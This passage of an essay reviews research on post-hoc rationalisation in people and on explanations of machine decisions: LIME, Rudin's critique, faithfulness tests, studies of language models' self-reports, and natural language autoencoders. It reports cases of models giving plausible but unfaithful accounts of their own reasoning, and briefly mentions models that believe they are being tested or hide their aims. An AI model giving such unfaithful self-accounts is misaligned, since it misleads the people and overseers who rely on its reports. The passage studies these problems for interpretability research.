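This seems a fair criticism of the research on dissonance, and the 2024 replication has since cast doubt on whether one of its standard methods works. But a small average change can hide large changes in a few people. A mean shift of 0.07 points could come from 7 ratings in every 100 moving by a whole point while the other 93 stayed the same. The ratings also measure how much people like something, not the reasons they give. The loan officer who cites the applicant's income may completely rationalise her refusal without changing her opinion of him.

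Stafford doesn't discuss choice blindness, where the effect is not small. In a 2005 experiment, participants missed about three quarters of the swaps, and some went on to give reasons that could not have been theirs. But that figure measures how often people fail to notice a card trick, not how often they make up reasons when nobody has interfered with their choice.

To make such an estimate, researchers would need to study people who could have given the real reason. P.S. could not have told anyone about the snow, and a man holding the wrong photograph had no true answer when asked why he had chosen it. The loan officer who refuses someone because of his address often could give the real reason, but none of these experiments measured how often she would.

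## What rationalising is good for, and what exposing it proves

A loan officer who rejects an applicant because of his address may tell him that his income was too low simply to avoid an argument. The benefit of believing this herself is less obvious. Cushman argues that people who adjust their beliefs to fit what they have just done are often better informed afterwards, though we might expect them to make their next decision on worse information.

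### Cushman's theory

Festinger said that people rationalise to relieve an uncomfortable conflict between what they think and what they have done. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman compares this explanation to saying that we eat because we are hungry, which is true but doesn't explain why animals evolved to feel hunger.

Suppose a woman wants a cookie, knows that the cookies are in the kitchen, and walks into the living room. If she rationalises, she will decide that she never wanted a cookie, or that the cookies are in the living room. Either way, she has added a false belief to a wasted trip. Rationalising would only do harm if everything we did were either well reasoned or a mistake. Cushman thinks that much of what we do is neither, and his argument goes roughly like this:

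1. When people plan, they choose the action most likely to get them what they want, given what they believe.
2. Instincts, habits and social norms also move people to act, but without going through their beliefs and desires.
3. These influences are usually good guides, because natural selection shaped our instincts, rewards shaped our habits, and cultural evolution shaped our norms.
4. However, they only prompt a person to do something. To plan, she needs to know what is true and what is worth wanting.
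5. If she works out which beliefs and desires would have made her action rational, and adopts them, she can use them in planning.

Cushman calls the result a "useful fiction". It is a fiction because she didn't have those beliefs and desires when she acted.

One of his examples is a woman who recoils from snakes by instinct and doesn't know that many of them are venomous. She jumps back from a snake, wonders why, and concludes that snakes are dangerous. That isn't why she jumped, but it is worth believing. Her instinct works only when she sees a snake, whereas the belief might lead her to wear boots in long grass.

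She could also have explained her jump by supposing that snakes shoot crossbows. To rule this out, Cushman suggests that rationalising approximates a form of inference based on Bayes' theorem:

P(beliefs and desires | action) ∝ P(action | beliefs and desires) × P(beliefs and desires)

An explanation is more probable if it would have made the action likely and was plausible to begin with. Suppose, using invented figures, that the woman is at first 10 per cent confident that snakes are dangerous and 90 per cent confident that they are harmless. She assumes that a sensible person would jump back 90 per cent of the time if she thought snakes dangerous and 5 per cent of the time if she thought them harmless. Having jumped, she should be (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 67 per cent, confident that they are dangerous. Crossbows would explain the jump just as well, but that explanation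 was so improbable beforehand that it is still improbable after the jump.

This calculation wrongly treats the jump as planned. It still gives about the right answer if instinct makes people recoil mainly from dangerous things, as a planner would. If people recoiled just as often from harmless animals, her jump would be no evidence about snakes, and she should have stayed at 10 per cent. Cushman expects people to allow for some errors of this kind. Someone who leaps away from a rubber snake will probably dismiss the leap as a false alarm.

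People can acquire goals in the same way. A tennis player habitually rushes to the net after she serves because this has won her points. When she explains the habit, she says she wanted to gain an advantage while her opponent was off balance. If she adopts that as a goal, she can plan for it in later matches.

The loan officer would learn nothing of this kind from her explanation. Suppose she picked up her distrust of postcode A from older colleagues, who had learned from experience that loans there often went unpaid. If she rationalised her refusal by concluding that people in A are bad risks, she would at least recover what her colleagues knew. But she cites the applicant's income, so she draws the wrong lesson even if the distrust is well founded.

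### Does rationalising improve anyone's plans?

Cushman's example of a social norm is a Fijian taboo that forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood, most of it toxic. He says most mothers simply follow the taboo, and that by rationalising it they could learn that the food is dangerous and avoid giving it to babies or sick people. In a reply printed with *Rationalization is rational*, Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer point out that the original researchers had interviewed the mothers, and most already believed the food was risky. The mothers might have acquired this belief by rationalising, but the interviews don't show that they did. The interviews also make the example poor evidence that people follow norms without reasons.

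The theory also needs to predict when people will rationalise. Often they don't, and instead say "I always do that" or "it just feels bad". If rationalising helps people plan, those who do it more should plan better, and preventing it should make their plans worse. Cushman offers little direct evidence of either. In his response to the replies, he mentions cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients reflect critically on why they behave as they do, but this seems to support examining their explanations more than inventing them. People who persistently go over their past actions also tend to be anxious or depressed, and not especially good at planning.

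Some critics objected that rationalising has only tiny effects in experiments, such as one in which people believed they had chosen a holiday destination without seeing its name. Cushman replied that the experimenters had assigned those "choices" at random, so people had nothing to learn from them and were right to barely change their ratings. This is a good answer, but it also means such experiments can't show that rationalising is useful. A better test would start with a habit that works well, ask some people to explain it to themselves, and measure whether they then did better than others on a new problem.

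Critics most often complained that Cushman had neglected self-serving rationalisation. D'Cruz describes a scientist whose colleagues warn her that her research is fundamentally unsound. She tells herself that they can't understand ideas as original as hers, and keeps going even when it threatens her career. She is rationalising a wish, which contains no accumulated wisdom for her to extract.

Cushman accepted the distinction and now separates "self-serving" rationalisation, which makes us look good to ourselves or others, from "self-benefitting" rationalisation, which passes useful information to our reasoning. He thinks both may use the same mental machinery, but concedes that the self-serving kind is what people usually mean by the word. He also admits that the key question is whether self-benefitting rationalisation really happens.

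### Rationalising for an audience

In another reply to *Rationalization is rational*, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that people rationalise mainly to protect their reputations. If so, people should rationalise more when others are watching, and choose reasons those others will accept. Altay and Mercier cite experiments in which people felt less need to rationalise what they had done in private. In another study, having to justify a choice made people in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise option and people in the United States less likely to. If rationalising were purely a private way of learning, it probably wouldn't depend so much on the audience.

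In *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020) propose a different social benefit. People who rationalise have more coherent motives, so others can predict what they will do and are more willing to cooperate with them, though their beliefs can become less accurate. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people thought a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, although the child's circumstances were the same.

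Stanford and colleagues also argue that Cushman's process would escalate. In their example, a woman walks her dog along the road instead of the river without knowing why, and decides she must be afraid of the river path. The next day she has both the new fear and the original impulse, so her aversion is stronger than the fear alone can explain. Each time she rationalises, she becomes more afraid, until the river terrifies her. However, a moderate fear is enough to explain why she takes the road on both days, so it isn't clear why the second walk should make her more afraid.

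Predictability seems a real benefit, and Cushman agrees that rationalising may help people act together. But rationalising makes a person more predictable only if she then acts on the reasons she gives. If the officer cites income but keeps deciding by postcode, anyone who believes her will predict her decisions less accurately than before.

### Reasons people grow into

In *Post hoc ergo propter hoc* (2017), the philosopher Jesse Summers argues that sincere rationalisation has two benefits when people take their own explanations seriously.

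The first is that it helps us work out which reasons are good ones. If you say you bought a book because you wanted to write in the margins, you imply that this is a good reason to buy a book, for you or anyone else, whereas "because it's purple" normally wouldn't be a reason. You are then under some pressure to be consistent. If the officer says that £18,000 is too little for an applicant from postcode A, she ought to refuse the next person from B who earns £18,000. If she doesn't want to, she may realise that income matters less to her than she said. But this works only if somebody remembers what she said last time. An employer who, like the participants in the hiring experiments, values whichever qualification his favourite candidate has could change his standards at every vacancy without noticing.

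The second benefit concerns choices among permissible options. Summers gives the example of someone who stopped eating meat because his best friend did, but says he stopped for ethical reasons. This explanation gives his meals a meaning they would lack if he said "I just don't". It might also connect them with other choices, such as what shoes to buy. Over time he may come to find the ethical reasons convincing and avoid meat because of them, though they would still not be why he stopped.

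He could apparently have both benefits without the false history by saying "I stopped because my friend did, but I've since found a better reason". That would still be an after-the-fact justification, and it would commit him to the same principle. Summers could reply that people often don't know what originally motivated them, so they can't state their original reason. They could still say that they don't know, though this may feel less satisfying. Summers accepts that the drawbacks of rationalising may outweigh the benefits.

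### What rationalising costs

Schwitzgebel and Ellis think rationalising harms knowledge far more than it helps, at least in moral and philosophical arguments. Someone who searches for evidence in a biased way will probably become more confident than she should be, which is dangerous if she is deciding whether to convict a defendant.

A person who rationalises makes it harder for others to correct her. If she gives her real reason, a critic can challenge either her conclusion or her grounds for it. If the critic refutes a reason that was never her real one, she can just look for another. She also finds it harder to correct herself, because when she examines her beliefs she tests the reasons she has given instead of the real ones. And she misleads people who trust her judgement. If an argument has convinced a sensible colleague, that is some reason to take it seriously, but not if she only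 thought of it after making up her mind.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis consider three defences of rationalisation. One is that our intuitions are sometimes more reliable than our arguments. You know it is normally wrong to take organs from an unwilling donor, and if your first argument for this fails, it makes sense to look for another instead of changing your mind. They agree, but suggest saying openly that you are relying on intuition, so that others can ask whether intuition is reliable on the subject. Cushman's snake-avoider could do the same by saying "I jumped, so perhaps snakes are dangerous".

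Another defence is that a community benefits from stubborn advocates of different views. Schwitzgebel and Ellis reply that the community also benefits when people say what actually moves them. The last defence is that only the quality of an argument matters, since bad arguments will soon be refuted. Schwitzgebel and Ellis are not confident that philosophers are good enough at recognising bad arguments, especially if many philosophers are biased in the same direction.

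These are mostly arguments about what we should expect, and nobody has measured whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Cushman and his critics also count different things as benefits and harms. He mainly asks whether rationalising helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and a habit of mind could do that while making people worse at philosophy.

### The debunking argument

People often accuse someone of rationalising in order to discredit what she believes. Suppose one juror says to another, "You only think he's guilty because of his face." Spelled out, this is a *debunking argument*:

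1. Some factor F produced the belief, and the stated reason did not.
2. F has no bearing on whether the belief is true.
3. So the belief is unjustified.

The first premise makes two claims, and evidence for one may not support the other. For instance, the stocking study showed that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but it didn't show that any individual shopper's stated reasons had no effect. A conclusion about the juror's present belief also requires a stronger premise, that the belief still rests on F, because she may have come to rely on the evidence later.

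The second premise matters because every belief has causes, and many of them are legitimate. White (2011), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy. You might believe this partly because you remember that the baby's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. That memory helps explain your belief and also supports it.

The factor behind a belief can be a guide to the truth even if the believer has no idea why. The woman who recoiled from the snake had an instinct sensitive to danger, although she couldn't have said so. To show that a factor is not a guide, we usually need to know something about the subject. We can test whether faces are a guide to guilt by comparing them with reliable records of who committed crimes. It is much harder to test whether disgust is a guide to what is wrong, because we would need some other way of telling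 which acts are wrong, and the people we are arguing with may not accept it.

If both premises are true of the juror, and she still relies on his face, the causal theory of basing implies that she isn't entitled to her belief, but it implies nothing about whether the man is guilty. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the *genetic fallacy*. As Schwitzgebel and Ellis point out, you can doubt someone's grounds while having no opinion about the conclusion. You may not know whether the stock market will rise tomorrow, but you can tell that hearing a man on television say so is not a good reason to believe it.

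If someone's belief is based on something that is no guide to the truth, we should stop treating the belief itself as evidence. Suppose a juror was 70 per cent sure that a man was guilty, and became 80 per cent sure when he saw how certain another juror was. If he learns that she was judging by the man's face, which is no guide to guilt, he should go back to 70 per cent, but he has no reason to go lower.

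Showing that someone's argument is a rationalisation doesn't show that the argument is bad. A chemist may first see the structure of benzene in a dream and still be able to defend it to his colleagues. An argument's origin matters more when we can't easily check the argument, because its author, like Yudkowsky's clever arguer, may have left things out, which gives us a reason to look for what is missing. If we look and find nothing, the argument is as strong as it would have been from anyone else.

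The same applies to the man who was refused a loan. If he proves that the officer refused him because of his address, he has shown that she had no good basis for her decision. He hasn't shown that he should get the loan, because his income may really be too low. He can reasonably ask for a new decision by someone who hasn't seen his address.

### Who gets to say that someone is rationalising?

A debunker's own beliefs also have causes. In *Psychological elitism*, Mitchell and Tetlock (2025) criticise the idea that certain experts deserve deference because they understand the subconscious causes of other people's judgements. These experts accept theories that say people have hidden motives and tell themselves false stories about why they think what they do, and Mitchell and Tetlock ask why the experts should be exempt.

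Some of their objections are that the debunker's first premise is hard to establish. Psychologists can usually explain the same behaviour in several ways, for example by a bias in how people process information or by a wish to protect their interests, and experiments seldom rule out all but one. An expert who picks the less flattering explanation may therefore be relying on something other than evidence. Dismissing people's own accounts as unreliable doesn't help, because the expert still has to show that her indirect methods are more accurate.

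Other objections concern disagreements about facts and values. Some researchers describe people who reject their scores on a test of implicit bias as defensive, although specialists disagree about what the test measures. Mitchell and Tetlock also imagine a voter from a racial minority who wants race to play no part in how people are treated, and so supports a Republican. An expert who says this voter is voting against his own interests has to decide what those interests are, and Mitchell and Tetlock see no reason to prefer the expert's values to the voter's. They add that peer review can't be relied on to catch such errors, since a paper may need to convince only an editor and two reviewers.

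One recommendation is to start from "epistemic parity", giving equal consideration to an expert's explanation of someone's opinion and the person's own. Under this approach, evidence may still come to favour one side.

Their argument is easy to misuse. A psychologist's political motives for calling voters irrational don't show that the voters are rational, and to think they do would be another case of the genetic fallacy. Mitchell and Tetlock mention a Supreme Court case in which some scholars suggested that research on the stigma of being gay, lesbian or bisexual reflected the researchers' personal interests. The American Psychological Association answered that we should judge research by its quality, not by the researcher's connection to the topic. This seems right, but the voter can likewise ask that his argument about race be judged on its merits.

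The demand for equal standards is therefore fair, but it protects some people more than others. It helps the voter, whose critic has little more than a theory about people like him. It helps the loan officer much less once the auditor has randomly altered her files and found that income hardly affects her decisions. She could reasonably ask whether anyone has tested the auditor for bias in the same way, but the answer wouldn't change her refusal rates.

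## Explanations given after a machine has decided

If the bank replaces its loan officer with a computer program, a refused applicant can still ask why. The program may output only "refuse", but a second program can analyse it and produce a reason. Machine-learning researchers call this a *post-hoc explanation* because it comes after the model (the program that has learned to make the decisions) has made a decision. The term is not a criticism, since an explanation found afterwards can still be correct, as when a pathologist identifies the true cause of a death.

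A post-hoc rationalisation is given after a decision and misstates how the decision came about. *Justifiability and AI* reports some critics' complaint that post-hoc explanations of machine decisions are merely rationalisations. To assess this complaint, we have to ask whether an explanation identifies what the decision depended on, because an accurate explanation can also come after the decision.

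### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities people want in an explanation. A *plausible* explanation convinces its readers, while a *faithful* one accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Ehsan and colleagues built their *Frogger* program to write plausible remarks, and nothing in its training ensured that they were faithful.

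*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can be plausible even if the model's output is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that someone will reoffend and an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing she could receive.

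An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to how the model reached its answer, so helpfulness is not a good test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imaginary system that highlights parts of a text to explain a model's answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better with the system than without it because they trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlighted words were not chosen for their role in the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people shouldn't judge faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

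A better test is to delete the words listed as important in an explanation and see whether the output changes. The auditor did roughly this with the loan officer's files, and the test has the same weakness with officers like Marion, who would refuse an applicant on either of two grounds. Another common test is based on the assumption that two models must reason the same way if they always give the same outputs. Colin is a counterexample because he makes all the same decisions as Marion but stops reading when he sees postcode A.

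Because tests like these nearly always find some failure, Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to keep proving that more methods are not strictly faithful. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs, and to say when it is faithful enough to be useful.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which explains a single output by fitting a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour on similar inputs. Suppose a program sorts messages from internet discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. To explain why it put one message under atheism, LIME goes through these steps:

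1. It treats the message as a list of words, each of which can be present or absent.
2. It makes many variants of the message by deleting words at random.
3. It runs the program on every variant and records the outputs.
4. It gives more weight to variants that are closer to the original.
5. It fits a formula that adds up a score for each word present, using only a handful of words.

In symbols, LIME finds the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*). Here *f* is the original model, *π* measures how close each variant is to the original message, and *Ω* penalises *g*'s complexity. *L* measures how poorly *g* matches *f*, and is the sum over all the variants of *π* × (*f*'s output − *g*'s output)².

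The program in this example classified 94 per cent of new messages correctly. But LIME's explanation of one output gave the most weight to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have no connection with either subject. The program had learned an accidental pattern in its training messages. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of them, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

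A person rationalising is unlikely to have given "because it says 'Posting'" as her reason. LIME does not select reasons for sounding respectable, and in this case it revealed a bad one. But it can also mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose three programs each follow the rules of a different officer at the bank. Petra's program refuses only people who both have a low income and live in postcode A. We give each program four versions of one file and write 1 for a refusal and 0 for a loan.

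| Version of the file | Marion's program | Colin's program | Petra's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, postcode A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low income, postcode B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| High income, postcode A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| High income, postcode B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we count all four versions equally, the formula that best fits Marion's program is 0.25 + 0.5 for a low income + 0.5 for postcode A. The formula for Petra's is the same except that it starts from −0.25. A reader who sees only the scores for income and postcode can't tell whether either ground was enough on its own or both were required. Colin's program gets the same formula as Marion's, so the explanation gives half the weight to an income that his program never checked.

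The formula is the same because LIME uses only inputs and outputs. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) says that such methods "do not even attempt to open the black box". Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as an advantage because it lets them explain any model. They accept that there may be no simple formula that is faithful when a model behaves irregularly even close to the case in question, but they can measure how well the formula fits and tell the user.

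### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that "explanations must be wrong". If an explanation were completely faithful to what a model computes, it would be equal to the model, and we could use it instead. Anything simpler must differ from the model somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and we may not know which cases those are.

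Rudin also argues that an explanation can match a model's outputs almost perfectly and still name the wrong factors. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, an explanatory model could imitate one of these models quite well with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black".

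Rudin thinks something like this happened in the controversy over COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race had an effect even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS's formula is probably not as simple as ProPublica assumed, so it may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She recommends calling models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. For important decisions, she would rather use a model that people can read. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information.

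Philosophers of science have answered that a useful explanation needn't be perfectly faithful. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* discusses the "rationalization objection" to methods like LIME and replies that they work much like idealised scientific models. A physics student who ignores air resistance can still understand why a dropped stone speeds up. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, similarly argues that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends these methods, provided researchers validate them properly, and adds that biomedical researchers have used them to generate new hypotheses.

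This is a good answer to the argument that explanations must be wrong because they are simpler than the model. A loan officer who truthfully says "your income was too low" also leaves out nearly everything that happened in her head. But the same answer doesn't work for the example about race. The student knows that she has left out the air and roughly how much difference it makes, whereas a prisoner who reads that the model marked him down for his race has learned something false about what it used. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) sensibly allows that post-hoc methods can give a weaker kind of understanding of a model, but not the kind that requires knowing how the model produces its outputs.

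Jacovi and Goldberg reply instead that we also have to check models that are supposed to explain themselves. Researchers once assumed that *attention*, a set of numbers inside many language-processing models that seems to show which words matter, was a built-in explanation. Later work cast doubt on whether it was faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning applies little to three short rules that anyone can follow by hand. Rudin's advice therefore seems right where such rules work as well as an opaque model, but nobody has found rules this simple for writing a legal letter or translating a poem.

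### Predicting a decision, narrating it and explaining it

Language models can also produce reasons for decisions that people have made. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) is about these accounts of human choices, not about models' accounts of their own decisions. It sets out three claims, which this table lists in order of the evidence they need, from least to most.

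| Claim | What supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: the model captures patterns in what people choose | It predicts choices it has not seen | Why people made those choices |
| Rationale: the model gives coherent, plausible accounts of choices | Readers or experts find the accounts convincing | Whether the accounts reflect the source of the decision |
| Explanation: the model's account reflects what produced or shaped the decision | Tests that tie the account to a specified cause and rule out mere rationalising | Other tasks, people and causes that nobody tested |

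Suppose a language model reads a thousand of the loan officer's old files, predicts her refusals accurately, and writes for each that the applicant's income was too low. Since most people in postcode A earn little, it could predict well from income alone. Its accounts would also sound convincing, because banks do refuse people for low income. Wang calls such a system a predictor followed by a narrator, and says that accurate predictions and convincing accounts don't show that it has explained anything.

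He would first make the researchers say what they claim to have explained, such as what the officer paid attention to or which rule she followed. They should then ask whether a system that only narrates would have passed the same test. They could check by telling the model that the officer made the opposite decision. If it explains the false decision as fluently as the true one, its fluency is not evidence that it found her reasons. Researchers did much the same to people in the choice blindness experiments when they swapped the photographs.

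An account can faithfully reflect the language model's own calculations and still be wrong about the officer, because the two could reach "refuse" in different ways. Wang argues that the evidence people usually offer supports prediction or rationale rather than explanation, but doesn't claim that language models can never explain human decisions.

### How a language model added two numbers

When someone asks a language model to explain its answer, the same model produces both the answer and the explanation, so we might expect a better explanation than an outsider could give. To check whether it is better, researchers need to know what happened inside the model when it produced the answer.

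A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces the next piece of text. These intermediate numbers are its *activations*. Anyone with access to the model can record them all, but they are unlabelled, so researchers have to work out what they represent and then test their interpretation by changing the activations. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an experiment that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published in 2025. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found activations that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced these with activations representing California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

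The same Anthropic research looked at how the model added 36 and 59. The activations showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the total at somewhere near 92, and the other calculated the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, then added the tens.

Carrying the 1, the method schools teach, correctly justifies the answer 95, but it is not how the model reached it. The researchers suggested that the model had learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, but had to find its own way of doing them. If so, it would describe the schoolbook method whatever method it had used.

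This example covers only one kind of sum in one model. The question was also a little ambiguous, since a teacher who asks "How did you get that?" often just wants to see some working. The evidence about the activations is indirect, because the researchers traced the calculations in a more readable substitute that they had trained to imitate the model. Šekrst and Geld point out that findings from a substitute hold for the original only if the substitute is faithful. The Dallas experiment partly addresses this worry, because the researchers saw the original model's answer change.

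### When a self-report counts as self-knowledge

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a modest standard under which a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. They leave open whether the model is conscious.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini, a Google model, to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its account included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. They think by far the most likely explanation is that the model was imitating how people describe writing poems.

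Comșa and Shanahan are more impressed by an example involving *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. People have no such setting, so the model couldn't simply copy a human report. Gemini sometimes estimated its own temperature correctly by considering how predictable its recent text had been. They count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the setting shaped the text and the text led to the estimate. However, anyone else who read the text could have made the same estimate. Gemini learned about itself by inference, as a person might realise from their own handwriting that they are tired.

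### Models that report how they weigh things

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, much as Morris and colleagues had tested people choosing homes. The researchers invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make, such as Macbeth buying a flat or Thor buying a refrigerator. Every option had five features, and each character had a random weight from −100 to 100 for each feature. The researchers then trained the models on 50 of each character's choices without stating the weights.

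After this training, the researchers had the models make new choices and inferred from these choices how the models were weighing each feature. They then asked the models for their weights in separate conversations, so that the models couldn't work them out by looking back at their choices. The models couldn't guess the weights from common sense either, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The table shows how closely various figures correlated with the weights the models were actually using.

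| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The weights the researchers had intended | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| The models' own reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Their reports after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports from the original models, without the training | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The original models are comparable to Nisbett and Wilson's observers, who knew what people tend to want but nothing about the particular person choosing. The trained models did far better, so their reports contained information that general knowledge couldn't supply. In the practice stage, the researchers showed the models correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, so memorising answers can't explain the improvement.

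Even so, the reports may not depend on the weights the model uses to choose. Training on Macbeth's choices might have separately changed how the model chooses flats and how it describes Macbeth's tastes. The reports would then be accurate, but they might stay the same if something later changed only the choices. Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether the models introspect.

### Explanations that keep up with changes

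In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model's behaviour changes, mainly using Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. In one task, they gave it multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A" and asked how its answer would change if they removed the hint. They could check its explanations by removing the hint and seeing what it answered.

The researchers trained the model on correct explanations of its original behaviour. They penalised it for changing that behaviour, but the training still changed some of its answers, so some of the explanations became out of date. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time, whereas a model that had only learned to repeat its training explanations would have described the old behaviour. The figure was 82 per cent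 when the task was to judge whether people telling stories about themselves had behaved badly, and 63 per cent when it was to decide whether to refuse a request.

These explanations come close to meeting the second condition for tracking, that a different cause would have led to a different statement. Guo and colleagues also altered the model's activations while it worked on the questions with hints. Alterations that changed its answer tended to change its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. This suggests that the answer and the explanation share some calculations. We would also want to know whether they do in the case of Macbeth's flats.

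The result depends heavily on how the researchers trained the model. When they removed the penalty for changing its behaviour, the behaviour changed more, and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. The explanations are also narrow. If a model correctly predicts what it would answer without a hint, we learn whether the hint mattered, but not how the model arrived at its answer.

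### Evidence of failure

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, studied 21 models without any special training. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail that makes one of them ungrammatical. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so the researchers could measure directly which sentence each model was more likely to produce. They also asked each model questions such as which sentence was better English.

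A model's answers might match its own probabilities only because all good models agree about English. So Song and colleagues compared each model with others, including near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match its twin's. They found no such advantage. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers predicted the other's probabilities, with no further gain when the two were the same model.

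This is a stricter comparison than the one in *Self-Interpretability*, where the original models had never learned the characters' tastes. But the researchers asked "Which is the better English sentence?", and a model could answer that well from texts about grammar in its training data, without using its own probabilities. The experiment shows that we shouldn't treat such answers as readings of those probabilities. It is weaker evidence that a model couldn't report them if it were asked for them and trained to answer.

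*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested six models, most of them recent, on three short answers about happiness by students aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer. The models matched each answer to an author, were told the correct matches, and then explained what had led them to their guesses. With no information about where the answers came from, DeepSeek V4 matched only 23 per cent correctly, less than the third that random guessing would get on average. Its mean confidence was 88 per cent. Yet it used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, and in the examples that Lee read it was criticising its own reasoning.

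Lee concludes that such explanations are better read as a kind of plausible writing than as a readout of the process behind the guesses. The study doesn't establish this, because it compares DeepSeek's explanations with its accuracy, not with its internal calculations. If a model guesses badly because it relies on stereotypes, an explanation that says so is true. But DeepSeek gave its explanation after learning the right answers, and almost anyone would say "I stereotyped the writers" on finding out that the teenager wrote the formal text. We could learn more by giving the model false ages that made its correct guesses look like mistakes. If it blamed stereotyping then too, we would learn little from that explanation about how it had guessed. Three texts are too few to show how common any of this is, but the study does give us a reason not to trust a model's judgement just because it criticises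 itself well.

The successes and failures conflict less than they seem to. The models did best when researchers asked about named features or a particular hint, and had trained them on the behaviour or on explaining it. The addition case involved an intermediate process that nobody had trained the model to describe. People show a similar pattern. The renters could say how much size mattered to them, but the shoppers didn't know that position had influenced them. Several of these studies used models that are small or date from 2024, so their figures are a poor guide to how accurately the newest models describe themselves.

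### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic researchers have tried to translate a model's activations directly into English instead of asking the model to explain itself. They introduced *natural language autoencoders* to do this in 2026, and Šekrst and Geld examined the method the same year.

It uses two modified copies of the model. One writes a short description of an activation, and the other estimates the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the estimate as close as possible to the original. Anthropic's versions scored about 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect recovery and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation.

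A good score shows that the description contains enough information to pick out the activation, but Šekrst and Geld argue that it doesn't show that the description is true. They imagine a description which says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the part about the words, so the score might hardly change if we replaced the rest with "the model is estimating the reader's social class".

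The Anthropic researchers also ran experiments to supplement the score. In one, a description suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse" in the description, calculated how this changed the recreated activation, and made the same change in the model. It then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This is good evidence that the description reflected something in the model that affects the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but say such experiments don't show that the words describe the state's role correctly.

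For the rhyme, it hardly matters whether we call the state a plan or a tendency. The wording matters more when we describe a model as believing that someone is testing it. A state that merely registered artificial wording would also be stronger during tests and weaker when researchers made the wording more realistic, so we can't use those checks to decide whether "belief" is the right word. Anthropic advises users to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that other methods are hardest to find where the tool is most needed, such as when a model hides its aims. They propose marking every claim about what a state does as a hypothesis until someone has altered the state and checked the effect.

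### What carries over from people to machines

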